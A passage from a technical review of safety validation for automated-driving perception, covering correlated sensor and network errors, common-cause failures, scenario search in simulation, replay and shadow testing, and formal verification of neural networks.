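Complete independence would satisfy this condition with *c* = 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a larger constant and call the condition one-sided *c*-approximate independence. It is one-sided because errors that coincide less often than they would by chance do no harm. The same condition must also hold separately for false detections, which they call ghosts.

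If each system misses a danger with probability at most *p*, each pair contributes at most *cp*², so the majority misses with probability at most 3*cp*². False detections add the same amount:

P(dangerous error) ≤ 6*cp*²

With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples, here hours of driving, are enough to test each system. Reaching 95% confidence takes closer to 230,000 failure-free hours, still thousands of times fewer than a direct test would need.

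Everything depends on *c*, which is easier to judge in another form. It is the probability that the second system misses when the first one has missed, divided by how often the second misses overall. The table shows its effect when *p* is 10⁻⁵:

| Chance that the second misses when the first does | *c* | Bound on dangerous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
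| 0.1% | 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

If 1% of a system's misses coincide with a miss by another system, the bound is 600 times the target. To reach the target by making each system more reliable, with the 1% overlap unchanged, engineers would need to test each system for about 180 million hours without a failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect little overlap between the sensors' errors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while a camera is less prone to that mistake but works less well in bad weather. They expect fog, rain and snow to cause different errors in camera and lidar, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting ghosts from particles in the air. The model counts misses and ghosts separately, so these errors would not coincide.

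That is only partly convincing. Lidar does produce false detections in snow, but rain and fog also shorten its range by about 25%, which makes it miss distant objects in the same conditions as the camera. The 2017 paper gives no measurements of how often errors coincide.

### What a small correlation does

Gottschalk and colleagues express the same problem as a correlation between errors. For two systems that each fail with a small probability *p*, and whose failures have a correlation *ρ*,

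P(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

When *p* is 10⁻⁵, the second term is 10⁻¹⁰. A correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would call negligible, makes the first term 10⁻⁷, a thousand times larger. For rare failures, *ρ* is roughly the chance that the second system fails when the first does, so this example matches the last row of the table.

If two systems failed independently, the lower estimate would fall from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, which a large company could plausibly label. With a correlation of 0.01, it would fall only to 37 billion.

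Proving that the correlation is low enough also requires a great deal of testing. Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a developer wants to show that they fail together at most once in a billion hours. The second system must then fail in at most one of every 10,000 cases in which the first fails. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 30,000 failures of the first system, or three billion hours of testing. Testing the combined system directly would take just as long. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a general formula for the uncertainty of a correlation. The shortcut therefore saves testing only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the systems fail independently.

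### Errors shared by different networks

Using different networks is one obvious way to make errors more independent. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on two simple tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting small colour pictures into ten classes of animals and machines. They trained pairs of small networks and varied the training images, the network design and how they chose the starting values.

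| Task | Correlation of errors, same training images | Correlation of errors, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Colour pictures | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the design or the starting values made almost no difference. Even when all three differed, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.65. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would fail in roughly 60% of the rare cases in which the first failed.

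Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were about them. For the most uncertain eighth, the correlation fell to about 0.25. Where the networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly. Wrong labels could explain some of this, since two networks that both gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong. Whatever the cause, a second network would help little against these confident errors.

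They then trained two networks to avoid each other's mistakes. A mild version of this training lowered the correlation between their errors to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A strong version brought the correlation below 0.3, but largely by making the networks err much more often, which cut their average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

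Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Five networks that each saw a handwritten digit from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.25. Angles are a crude substitute for camera, lidar and radar, which measure different physical quantities and might have even less correlated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they do not carry over directly to such sensors. But the results do show that independence needs evidence, and that a different network design is very little evidence of it.

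### Objects that camera and lidar both miss

Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, separately on the same real sensor recordings. For each labelled object, they noted whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did. Their database covers about 400,000 objects from three public collections, and the detailed figures come from the 187,544 objects in nuScenes.

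Both detectors found 37.8% of these objects. The camera alone found 8.6%, the lidar alone 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera therefore missed 53.6% and the lidar 39.8%. If the misses were independent, neither would have found 0.536 × 0.398, or 21.3%, of the objects. The observed 31.2% is almost 1.5 times that.

Distance explains part of the difference, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. The same calculation can be repeated within each distance band:

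| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

In every distance band, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent. Independence within each band would make the overall figure 23.6%, so distance explains only about a quarter of the excess. Objects at the same distance still differ in size and in how much of them is hidden, which affects both sensors.

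The overlap is particularly large for lorries. The lidar detector missed 29.3% of them. The camera detector missed 51% of all lorries, but 90% of those that the lidar detector missed. The figures for lorries are not split by distance, so some of the lorries that the lidar detector missed were probably far away or largely hidden.

Cao and colleagues could also predict many of the joint misses. An object more than 50 m away with fewer than five lidar points on it had a 91% chance of being missed by both sensors.
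Having few points and being far away together raised the chance of a joint miss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The camera helped most with small objects. It was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of lorries. Its advantage was greatest between 10 and 30 m, where lidar points are already getting sparser.

Other detectors gave different percentages but a similar pattern. With three camera detectors of very different quality, the camera alone always found a larger share of pedestrians than of cars. The same was true in the public KITTI and Waymo recordings, which were made with different sets of sensors.

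Cao and colleagues used their results to map each sensor's reliability by distance, direction and density of lidar points. Adding the map to BEVFusion raised the network's mAP from 68.5 to 69.6. Retraining the same layers without the map gained only 0.3 points, and a random map lowered the score by 0.2. The gain was too small to be significant for GAFusion, which already adapts its weights in a more elaborate way. An engineer can look up any cell of the map and compare it with new data.

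The high miss rates are for single frames and include objects outside the car's path, so they do not show how often a car would fail to brake. A car has many frames in which to detect an object. A detection also counts only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one, so a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 m long counts as missed if the detector places the box 0.4 m too far away. The study did not cover false detections, radar or the effect of weather.

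The results also cannot be used to estimate *c* in Mobileye's argument. Both detectors miss the same object 1.46 times as often as independence predicts, but that ratio cannot exceed 1.9 when the camera misses over half of all objects. For systems that fail once in 100,000 hours, it could reach 100,000. The correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.40 overall and 0.16 within 10 m. If even the lower correlation applied to rare failures, two systems with *p* = 10⁻⁵ would fail together about 1.6 times in a million hours. No one has shown that it applies to rare failures, but the study does not support assuming a correlation near zero.

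### Common causes

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes several sensors or networks fail together. Snow is the clearest example. In simulated weather tests of BEVFusion, the most severe snow left both the fusion network and a lidar-only detector with almost no correct detections.

Less obviously, one hot day could affect both lidar and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) cites separate studies in which temperature changes shifted the calibration of each. The paper sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, and says that no one had systematically catalogued the combinations before. It also comes with 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings. Engineers can use these to study what happens when faults coincide, but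 not to estimate how often that happens on the road.

Stationary objects are another shared cause of failure. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW checked its first system that lets the driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper notes that radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same one. The lorry stopped in the car's lane in the example is such an object.

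Networks can also fail together because of their training data. If two developers train on the same recordings, and the labels leave out overturned lorries, both networks may learn to treat an overturned lorry as background. If the test recordings have the same gap, no one will count the misses. Training each network on separately collected and labelled data reduces this risk. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, changing the training images was the only change that clearly lowered the correlation.

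Finally, an attacker can deliberately create a common cause of sensor failure. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites *Invisible for both camera and LiDAR* (2021), a security paper on physical attacks against systems that combine the two sensors. An attacker looks for the rare object or situation that defeats every sensor at once, so failure rates from ordinary driving are a poor guide to how well a car would resist an attack.

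### Models that allow for dependence

Engineers can include common causes of sensor failure in their calculations. Werling and colleagues begin with a simple case in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. To allow for the limited data, they add one to each count and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

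They then drop the assumption of independence and look for conditions that affect several sensors. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time. Two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% otherwise, and within each condition their misses are independent. Each detector misses 0.2% on average, so a calculation that ignored the fog would predict that both miss 4 obstacles in a million. The correct figure is

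0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0001

or 101 in a million, about 25 times as many. Nearly all of them occur in fog.

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many conditions. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. It can also include causes that affect more than the sensors. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also lengthens the braking distance by making the road slippery. An engineer who treated detection and braking as independent would underestimate how often late detections coincide with long braking distances.

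Other models do not require the engineer to identify the cause. In the beta-factor model, a fixed share of each system's failures, *β*, affects all systems at once. For two systems that each fail with probability 10⁻⁵, a *β* of 1% gives a joint probability of about 10⁻⁷. The beta-binomial model lets the probability of a miss vary from one encounter to the next. The chance that two detectors both miss is the square of the average miss probability plus the variance of the miss probability across encounters. In the fog example, the square contributes 4 in a million and the variance 97 in a million. Betschinske and colleagues describe earlier work that applied this model to the sensors of automated cars.

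For quantities such as detection distance, engineers can use a copula, a function that describes how several variables depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed. A copula fitted to data from ordinary driving may understate how often two extreme values occur together, and crashes tend to happen when values are extreme.

All these models need estimates of how strongly sensor failures depend on one another, which Werling and colleagues acknowledge are hard to make because failures are so rare. Engineers can measure how often two sensors miss the same object in fog, since fog is common enough to test in. They cannot do this for a cause no one has thought of, and a beta factor of 1% chosen by expert judgement may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The models are most useful for showing engineers which assumption the result depends on, and therefore what to measure. Deliberately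 searching for hard scenes can supply some of the missing data.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Companies disagree about how much adding lidar and radar to cameras improves safety. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines all three in its driverless cars.

Weast argues for using several sensors, but only if they work separately. He criticises merging all sensors into one channel, because mud on the camera lens could disable all of it. He would build one system that can drive safely with cameras alone and another that can do so with radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. His goal is one failure in ten million hours, compared with one injury crash in about 50,000 hours for human drivers.

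Like Mobileye's, his argument depends on the channels failing independently. The combined system misses the goal if more than about one in a thousand failures of one channel coincide with a failure of the other. The argument also doesn't apply to most fusion networks in current research, because they merge the sensors' features before detecting anything. Standard BEVFusion detected nothing without lidar, even though its cameras were still working.

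There is a reasonable case for using cameras alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who favour several sensors, list the camera's advantages as high resolution, texture and low price. A cheap system can go into more cars, so it may prevent more crashes than a better system in a few. Extra sensors also have to be calibrated and kept aligned, and the software needs a rule for handling conflicting readings. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, each added sensor brings its own false activations. Weast considers these merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but in dense traffic many drivers don't. Adding a sensor can also make detection worse, as the K-Radar tests with obscured camera images showed.

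The figures from Cao and colleagues support part of each argument. The lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed, which is a substantial gain for a developer whose main concern is missed objects. But it missed the other 58%, so lidar adds far less protection than developers would expect if they assumed independent failures and multiplied the two rates. The camera detector was also the weaker of the two, with an mAP of 55.0 against 65.5, and lidar would add less to a better one. To settle the dispute, developers would have to publish how often each arrangement misses obstacles and brakes falsely on the same roads, at the thresholds their cars use.

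The answer may also differ between AEB and driverless cars. With AEB, the driver acts as a second channel, and a camera-only system may be good enough as long as the driver and camera fail at different times. They often do, because a driver's distraction does not affect the camera. But darkness, fog and a low sun impair eyes and cameras together. Radar is much less sensitive to all three, so it can add protection when the driver is least able to help. A driverless car lacks that second channel, so its developer needs much stronger evidence that the sensors do not fail together.

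## Searching for failures in simulation and recorded drives

Rare failures can take millions of kilometres of driving to appear, so engineers also look for them deliberately. They describe a dangerous situation with a few numbers, simulate it, and let a search program change the numbers until the simulated car fails. This is a form of scenario-based testing, which tests a car in chosen situations instead of over long distances.

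### How a search finds a failure

The engineer first chooses the parameters, such as the car's speed, the angle of the obstacle, the lighting and how much of the obstacle is hidden, and sets a range for each. Trying every combination is rarely practical. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 cases, which would take 139 days at two minutes per simulation.

A search program needs far fewer runs because it uses earlier results to choose the next case. To do this, it needs a score that measures how close the car came to a collision. If the score only recorded whether the car crashed, every case before the first crash would get the same score.

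For the car at 20 m/s, a suitable score is the distance left in front of the lorry when the car stops. The car starts 50 m away, needs 25 m to brake and covers 11.8 m during the full delay of 0.59 s. If the network takes a time *t* to detect the lorry, the spare distance is

*s* = 50 − 25 − 11.8 − 20*t* = 13.2 − 20*t*

A negative result means a collision. Suppose the search varies the lorry's angle across the lane and the light level, as a percentage of full daylight. The detection times in this example are invented.

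| Run | Angle | Light | Time to detection | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 80% | 0.10 s | 11.2 m |
| 2 | 70° | 90% | 0.20 s | 9.2 m |
| 3 | 20° | 20% | 0.25 s | 8.2 m |
| 4 | 60° | 40% | 0.40 s | 5.2 m |
| 5 | 60° | 20% | 0.60 s | 1.2 m |
| 6 | 20° | 40% | 0.15 s | 10.2 m |
| 7 | 70° | 20% | 0.75 s | −1.8 m |

The program picks the first four cases at random. Runs 3 and 4 leave the least room, so it swaps their light values to create runs 5 and 6. It then creates run 7 by taking the most dangerous case so far, run 5, and turning the lorry by another 10°. In run 7 the car hits the lorry at 19 km/h. Run 2 had the same angle and run 3 the same light, but the car crashes only when the two are combined.

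Programs that select, recombine and slightly change cases in this way are called evolutionary algorithms. A common one, NSGA-II, can handle several scores at once, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment.

### Early searches

One of the first experiments of this kind tested a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. Each simulation took about two minutes, so they trained small neural networks to predict the scores and skipped cases that were unlikely to be dangerous.

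The search found more dangerous cases than random testing. In some, the system missed a pedestrian directly ahead or detected the person just before impact. The manufacturer's engineers had not found these cases by hand. Skipping simulations seemed to help, but the difference was not statistically significant over 40 repetitions. The method in a follow-up paper, *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018), found 78% more distinct critical cases than an ordinary evolutionary search.

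Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, looked for failures in a simulated braking system that used radar up to 30 m and a camera with a neural network beyond that. They simulated the system first with a network that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. The network could affect whether the car crashed only in cases that were safe in the first simulation and ended in a crash in the second, so they searched those cases for mistakes by the actual network.

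Some of those mistakes caused crashes. At 40 km/h and a distance of 40 m, the network missed a car in the middle of the road and the simulated vehicle hit it. Another candidate mistake, at 45 km/h and 50 m, was harmless, as was one at less than 5 m, where the brake relied on radar. In a second simulator, a network trained to recognise cows classified 95% of its validation images correctly, yet most of the misclassifications the search found led to a collision.

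### Searching with a fast and a detailed simulator

Simple simulators are fast because they give the braking software the true position of every object. They cannot reveal detection failures because they don't run the detector. Detailed simulators generate sensor data for the detector but take longer. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when the two kinds of simulator would agree on whether a case was safe. Their program used the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement exceeded 80%, and the detailed one otherwise.

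In one test, a pedestrian crossed in front of a car that used lidar. The search varied both speeds and the distance at which the pedestrian started walking. The table gives averages over six three-hour searches and includes only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Method | Cases tested | Confirmed failures | Kinds of failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% |
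| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator, with some scores predicted | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The last column is the more useful measure, because hundreds of failures can have the same cause. The third method found twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but they were far less varied. Failures include passing within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving, so not all failures were collisions.

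SimFusion still missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of cases that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. The driving software, Autoware Mini, groups lidar points into objects without a neural network, so these numbers do not apply to a learned detector.

A search can also look for errors in the fusion step. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes such a search on Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar. After each simulated crash, the program repeats the scene but replaces the normal fusion with the best available sensor data. If the car avoids the crash, the program reports a fusion error. For example, if the camera located a lorry correctly but the fusion rule used a wrong radar reading, the second run would show that the correct information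 was available.

For a system with several sensors, the search should also vary faults between them, such as the frozen images, delays and shifted mountings that Possenti and colleagues point to. These faults can corrupt the merged data while each sensor still appears to work normally, so a search that varies only weather and traffic would miss them.

### Testing the detector or the whole car

Engineers can test a detector on stored images and compare its output with labels. This is an open-loop test, because nothing the software does affects the next image. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a real or simulated car, and its braking changes what the sensors measure next.

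Two detectors with the same open-loop score can lead to different outcomes. Suppose each detects the lorry in 54 of 60 frames, at 30 frames a second. The first misses isolated frames, which the tracker can fill in. The second misses six frames in a row when the car has to start braking, and the tracker loses track of the lorry. The car then brakes 0.2 s late and hits the lorry at 29 km/h.

Real cars show the same mismatch. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, disturbed camera and lidar data in 72 ways. They measured the effect on recordings, then applied the disturbances live in a Volkswagen Passat driving itself past parked cars at 20 km/h. The table gives some of the lidar results, which were also obtained with Autoware Mini.

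| Disturbance to the lidar data | Detections kept on recordings | Severity levels at which the drive failed |
|---|---|---|
| Points removed at random | 74% | none of three |
| Some laser beams removed | 75% | two of three |
| Patches removed | 94% | none of three |
| Noise on the points of other vehicles | 94% | all three |
| Sudden large errors in some points | 96% | all three |

The first two disturbances removed about the same share of detections, but only one of them caused failures. The last disturbance had the smallest effect on recordings, yet it made every drive fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed parked cars briefly disappearing from the software's list and reappearing, which may have kept the software from settling on a path. They apparently ran each condition only once, so some results could be due to chance. They also tested steering around obstacles more than emergency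 braking.

A better detector score can reduce the mismatch. The usual scores treat a box placed 2 m too near the same as one placed 2 m too far away, although only the second can make the car brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that also depends on whether the box covers the object and whether the box's near side is no further away than the object's. Across several detectors, the correlation with the collision rate in simulation was 0.93 for this score and 0.70 for mean average precision (mAP). A correlation of 0.70 means that differences in mAP account for only about half of the variation in the collision rate.

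End-to-end models have the same problem, because engineers often score them by how closely their planned path matches a human driver's. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that such scores predicted closed-loop driving performance even less well than earlier studies had reported. A score that took the model's uncertainty into account improved the correlation by over 13%.

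### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can replay the sensor data from an old drive through new software and compare its decisions with what happened. Uber did this with the Tempe recording and a later version of its software. Replay uses real sensor data and is easy to repeat after every software change.

However, the recording stays the same whatever the new software does. If the new version brakes gently at 2 m/s² where the recorded car did not brake, after one second a car running it would be 1 m further back and 2 m/s slower than the recording shows. Replay is therefore reliable only up to the first decision that differs. That is often enough to identify a false activation, since the unnecessary brake command is itself the failure. For a missed object, an engineer can see when the new software first detects it and calculate whether the car would have stopped in time.

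Old recordings may also reduce the distance that a developer has to drive. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that divides a false activation into two steps. The software first wrongly predicts a collision, then decides to brake. If the limit is one false activation per million kilometres, and at most 1% of false predictions lead to braking, the developer only needs to show that false predictions occur less than once per 10,000 km. That takes about 30,000 km of driving without a false prediction, instead of three million km without a false activation.

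But the 1% figure needs evidence too. Supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 300 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 10,000 km, collecting them would again take three million kilometres of driving. Recordings from earlier car models could supply them, but only if the old data trigger the same kinds of false prediction as the new car's sensors would. Betschinske and colleagues say this still has to be investigated.

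### Silent running in customer cars

A carmaker can install new software in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes. The software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done. Engineers call this shadow mode. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 km a day, the carmaker collects records from three million kilometres of driving daily.

The method is well suited to finding false activations. If the silent software commands full braking and the driver carries on without incident, the command was almost certainly unnecessary. Missed objects are harder to find, because a driver who brakes hard when the software issues no braking command may have been avoiding an obstacle or may have nearly missed a turning.

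Cars usually cannot send all their sensor data to the manufacturer, so they might upload only the seconds around a disagreement between the driver and the software. If both overlook a pedestrian who steps back in time, they don't disagree, so the car uploads nothing. Silent running also has the same limit as replay, because once the driver acts, the sensors no longer show what would have happened if the new software had been in control.

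### Establishing where objects really were

To count misses, an engineer needs to know what was really on the road. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this reference data as a basic part of any test, alongside the pass criteria, the measurements and the scenario.

On a test track, both vehicles can carry satellite receivers that use correction signals. The system in Lambertenghi and colleagues' Passat is accurate to about 2 cm. If both vehicles have independent errors of that size, the measured distance between them is typically off by about 3 cm. Differences between the two vehicles' clocks often matter more, just as delays between a car's own sensors do.

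Other road users carry no such receivers, so people or software label recordings from public roads afterwards. They can use later frames that the car did not yet have. A shape that is unclear at 50 m may be obvious at 15 m, and if the object did not move, the labeller can work out where it was in the earlier frames. A second, better set of sensors on the roof can also provide a reference.

A reference can miss the same objects as the system it is used to check. If labellers rely on lidar, they may leave out a dark object that returned no points, and the detector is then not penalised for missing it. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared detections on disturbed recordings with those on the undisturbed originals. This comparison requires no labels, but it cannot reveal an object that the software missed in both versions.

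### How realistic are simulated sensors?

Radar is particularly hard to simulate. Car radars commonly use waves about 4 mm long, and echoes from different parts of a lorry can strengthen or cancel each other. Moving one reflecting surface by 1 mm, a quarter of a wavelength, can make echoes that strengthened each other cancel instead, or the reverse. No practical model of a lorry is that precise, so a simulator can at best reproduce how strong the echoes usually are and how much they vary. It also has to include echoes that bounce off the road or a crash barrier and make an object appear in the wrong place.

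Lidar is easier to simulate in clear weather, because engineers can trace each laser pulse to the first surface it hits. Rain, fog and snow are harder. In a simplified method that Lambertenghi and colleagues use, a point at distance *d* remains with probability

*P* = *e*<sup>−*αd*</sup>

With *α* = 0.02 per metre, 61% of the points at 25 m and 37% of those at 50 m remain. At a given distance, this formula removes strong and weak echoes at the same rate, but real fog removes weak ones first, so a dark trailer disappears before a reflective number plate.

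Lambertenghi and colleagues applied four snow models to the same lidar recordings. The software kept an average of 35%, 43%, 89% or 96% of its detections, depending on the model. Part of the gap may come from what each model counts as severe snow, but an engineer who used only one could conclude either that snow removes most detections or that it has little effect. Two of the models took more than 20 seconds per scan, while the simplified one took 1.6 milliseconds.

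For camera images, developers increasingly use neural networks to reconstruct scenes from real drives. They adjust a digital model of the street until its images match the recorded ones, then generate images from slightly different positions. The new images keep the real buildings and lighting, but their quality falls as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) runs its tests on 913 scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that works with such reconstructions. Each test ends when the simulated car collides, leaves the road or deviates too far.

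Engineers can measure a simulator's realism by comparing its raw sensor data with real data, for example the number of lidar points on a lorry at 50 m. They can also run the same detector on matching real and simulated scenes and compare its outputs. But the outputs may agree even if the detector relies on different parts of the two images.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues tried to measure this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026). They changed each image just enough to shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped which pixels had changed. They then compared the maps for 96 real images with those for their simulated counterparts. They used ten image generators and three camera networks that steer, find drivable road or find lane markings.

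Agreement between the outputs poorly predicted agreement between the maps. On scenes the generators had not trained on, the correlations between the two were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02. The maps are also uncertain, because a second attribution method ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks. Training generators to produce better-matching maps brought no significant improvement. The method is therefore more useful for finding suspicious scenes than for certifying a simulator.

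A simulator for a fusion network must also reproduce failures that affect several sensors at once, so adding errors to the camera, radar and lidar data independently is not enough.

### When a search finds no failure

A search may find no failures because it used the wrong simulator. In another SimFusion test, a slower car cut in ahead of the test car. Six searches with the fast simulator ran 3,675 cases in total and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches that used the detailed simulator from the start found 129 failures on average.

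The number of failures a search finds also depends on chance. In the pedestrian test, six searches with the same settings and the detailed simulator found between 32 and 150 failures. A small, isolated failure is especially easy to miss. If the car fails only when the lorry's angle is within a particular 2° of a 90° range and the light is within a particular 5% of its range, the failure covers 0.11% of all combinations, and 400 random cases would miss it 64% of the time. A search program does better than random sampling if the score falls gradually towards the failure, but it gets no such guidance if the network detects the lorry normally just outside that region.

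The result also applies only to the parameters the engineer chose. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' simulator did not let them vary the light automatically. Similarly, a search that never changes the trailer's colour provides no evidence about dark trailers.

A search also doesn't measure how often a car will fail on the road. The program was searching for failures, which is why 60% of SimFusion's cases failed in the pedestrian test. To turn such results into a failure rate, an engineer would have to know how often each case occurs in traffic and how far the simulator can be trusted.

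A search that finds no failures is more informative if engineers also plant known faults, such as a detector that ignores lorries at certain angles, and check whether the search finds them. If it finds nearly all of them and then finds nothing in the real software, similar faults are less likely to remain. But the search tests only individual cases, and the car could still fail in an untested case between them.

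## Proving bounds on a braking system with a learned detector

A mathematical proof can close the gaps between tested cases, because it covers every case in a set at once. For a neural network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, the statement to prove is

*f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*

For the stopped lorry, *X* might contain one camera image of it and every image that differs from it by at most two brightness steps, out of 255, in each pixel. *Y* might be every confidence score above 0.5. There are too many images in *X* to test one by one, because each pixel can take five values, so even a greyscale image of 100 pixels has about 10⁷⁰ variants.

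### Calculating with ranges

Verification tools avoid this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a tiny network computes

max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.2)

where *x* can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output stays above zero. The first term lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0.3 and 0.8, so the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.7. That proves nothing. The true output is always 0.2, but the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary separately.

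Splitting the range of *x* in half gives an output between −0.05 and 0.45 for each half, which is still not enough, but splitting it into quarters raises the lower bound to 0.075 and completes the proof. Engineers call this branch and bound. The best tools combine it with tighter bounds that preserve some of the link between terms. They return either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that breaks the requirement, but on a large network they may need so many splits that they run out of time first.

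### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108.

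The tools do very well on small networks with a few physical inputs. Three of them solved all 186 problems for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Those networks take only five numbers, so an engineer can state a range for each. Images are harder. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four image benchmarks a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025):

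| Networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Two small vision transformers | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The VGG16 benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out a proof, although some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The YOLO benchmark is the closest to emergency braking. It requires that at least one box still finds the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. To make this manageable, the benchmark replaces most of the original detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 × 52 pixels. None of the four benchmarks involves a fusion network.

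Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but training them to tolerate larger changes reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small colour pictures into ten classes. One trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would still be classified correctly under any such change. For a network trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

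The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many tools also calculate with exact numbers, while a car's computer rounds them, so a score very close to the threshold may fall on the other side in practice. The organisers want each tool to eventually write out its proof so that a separate program could check it.

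### Why "every image containing a pedestrian" is not such a set

The set of small changes to one image is easy to write down, but it covers very little of what a car encounters. If a pedestrian takes a step, many pixels change from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road, by far more than two brightness steps. An engineer would like a proof for every image containing a pedestrian, but nobody can express that set as limits on pixel values. A formula that could tell from the pixels whether a pedestrian was present would already be a perfect detector.

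Allowing every possible pixel value doesn't work either. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification then always produces counterexamples that look nothing like a real road, such as images with no texture.

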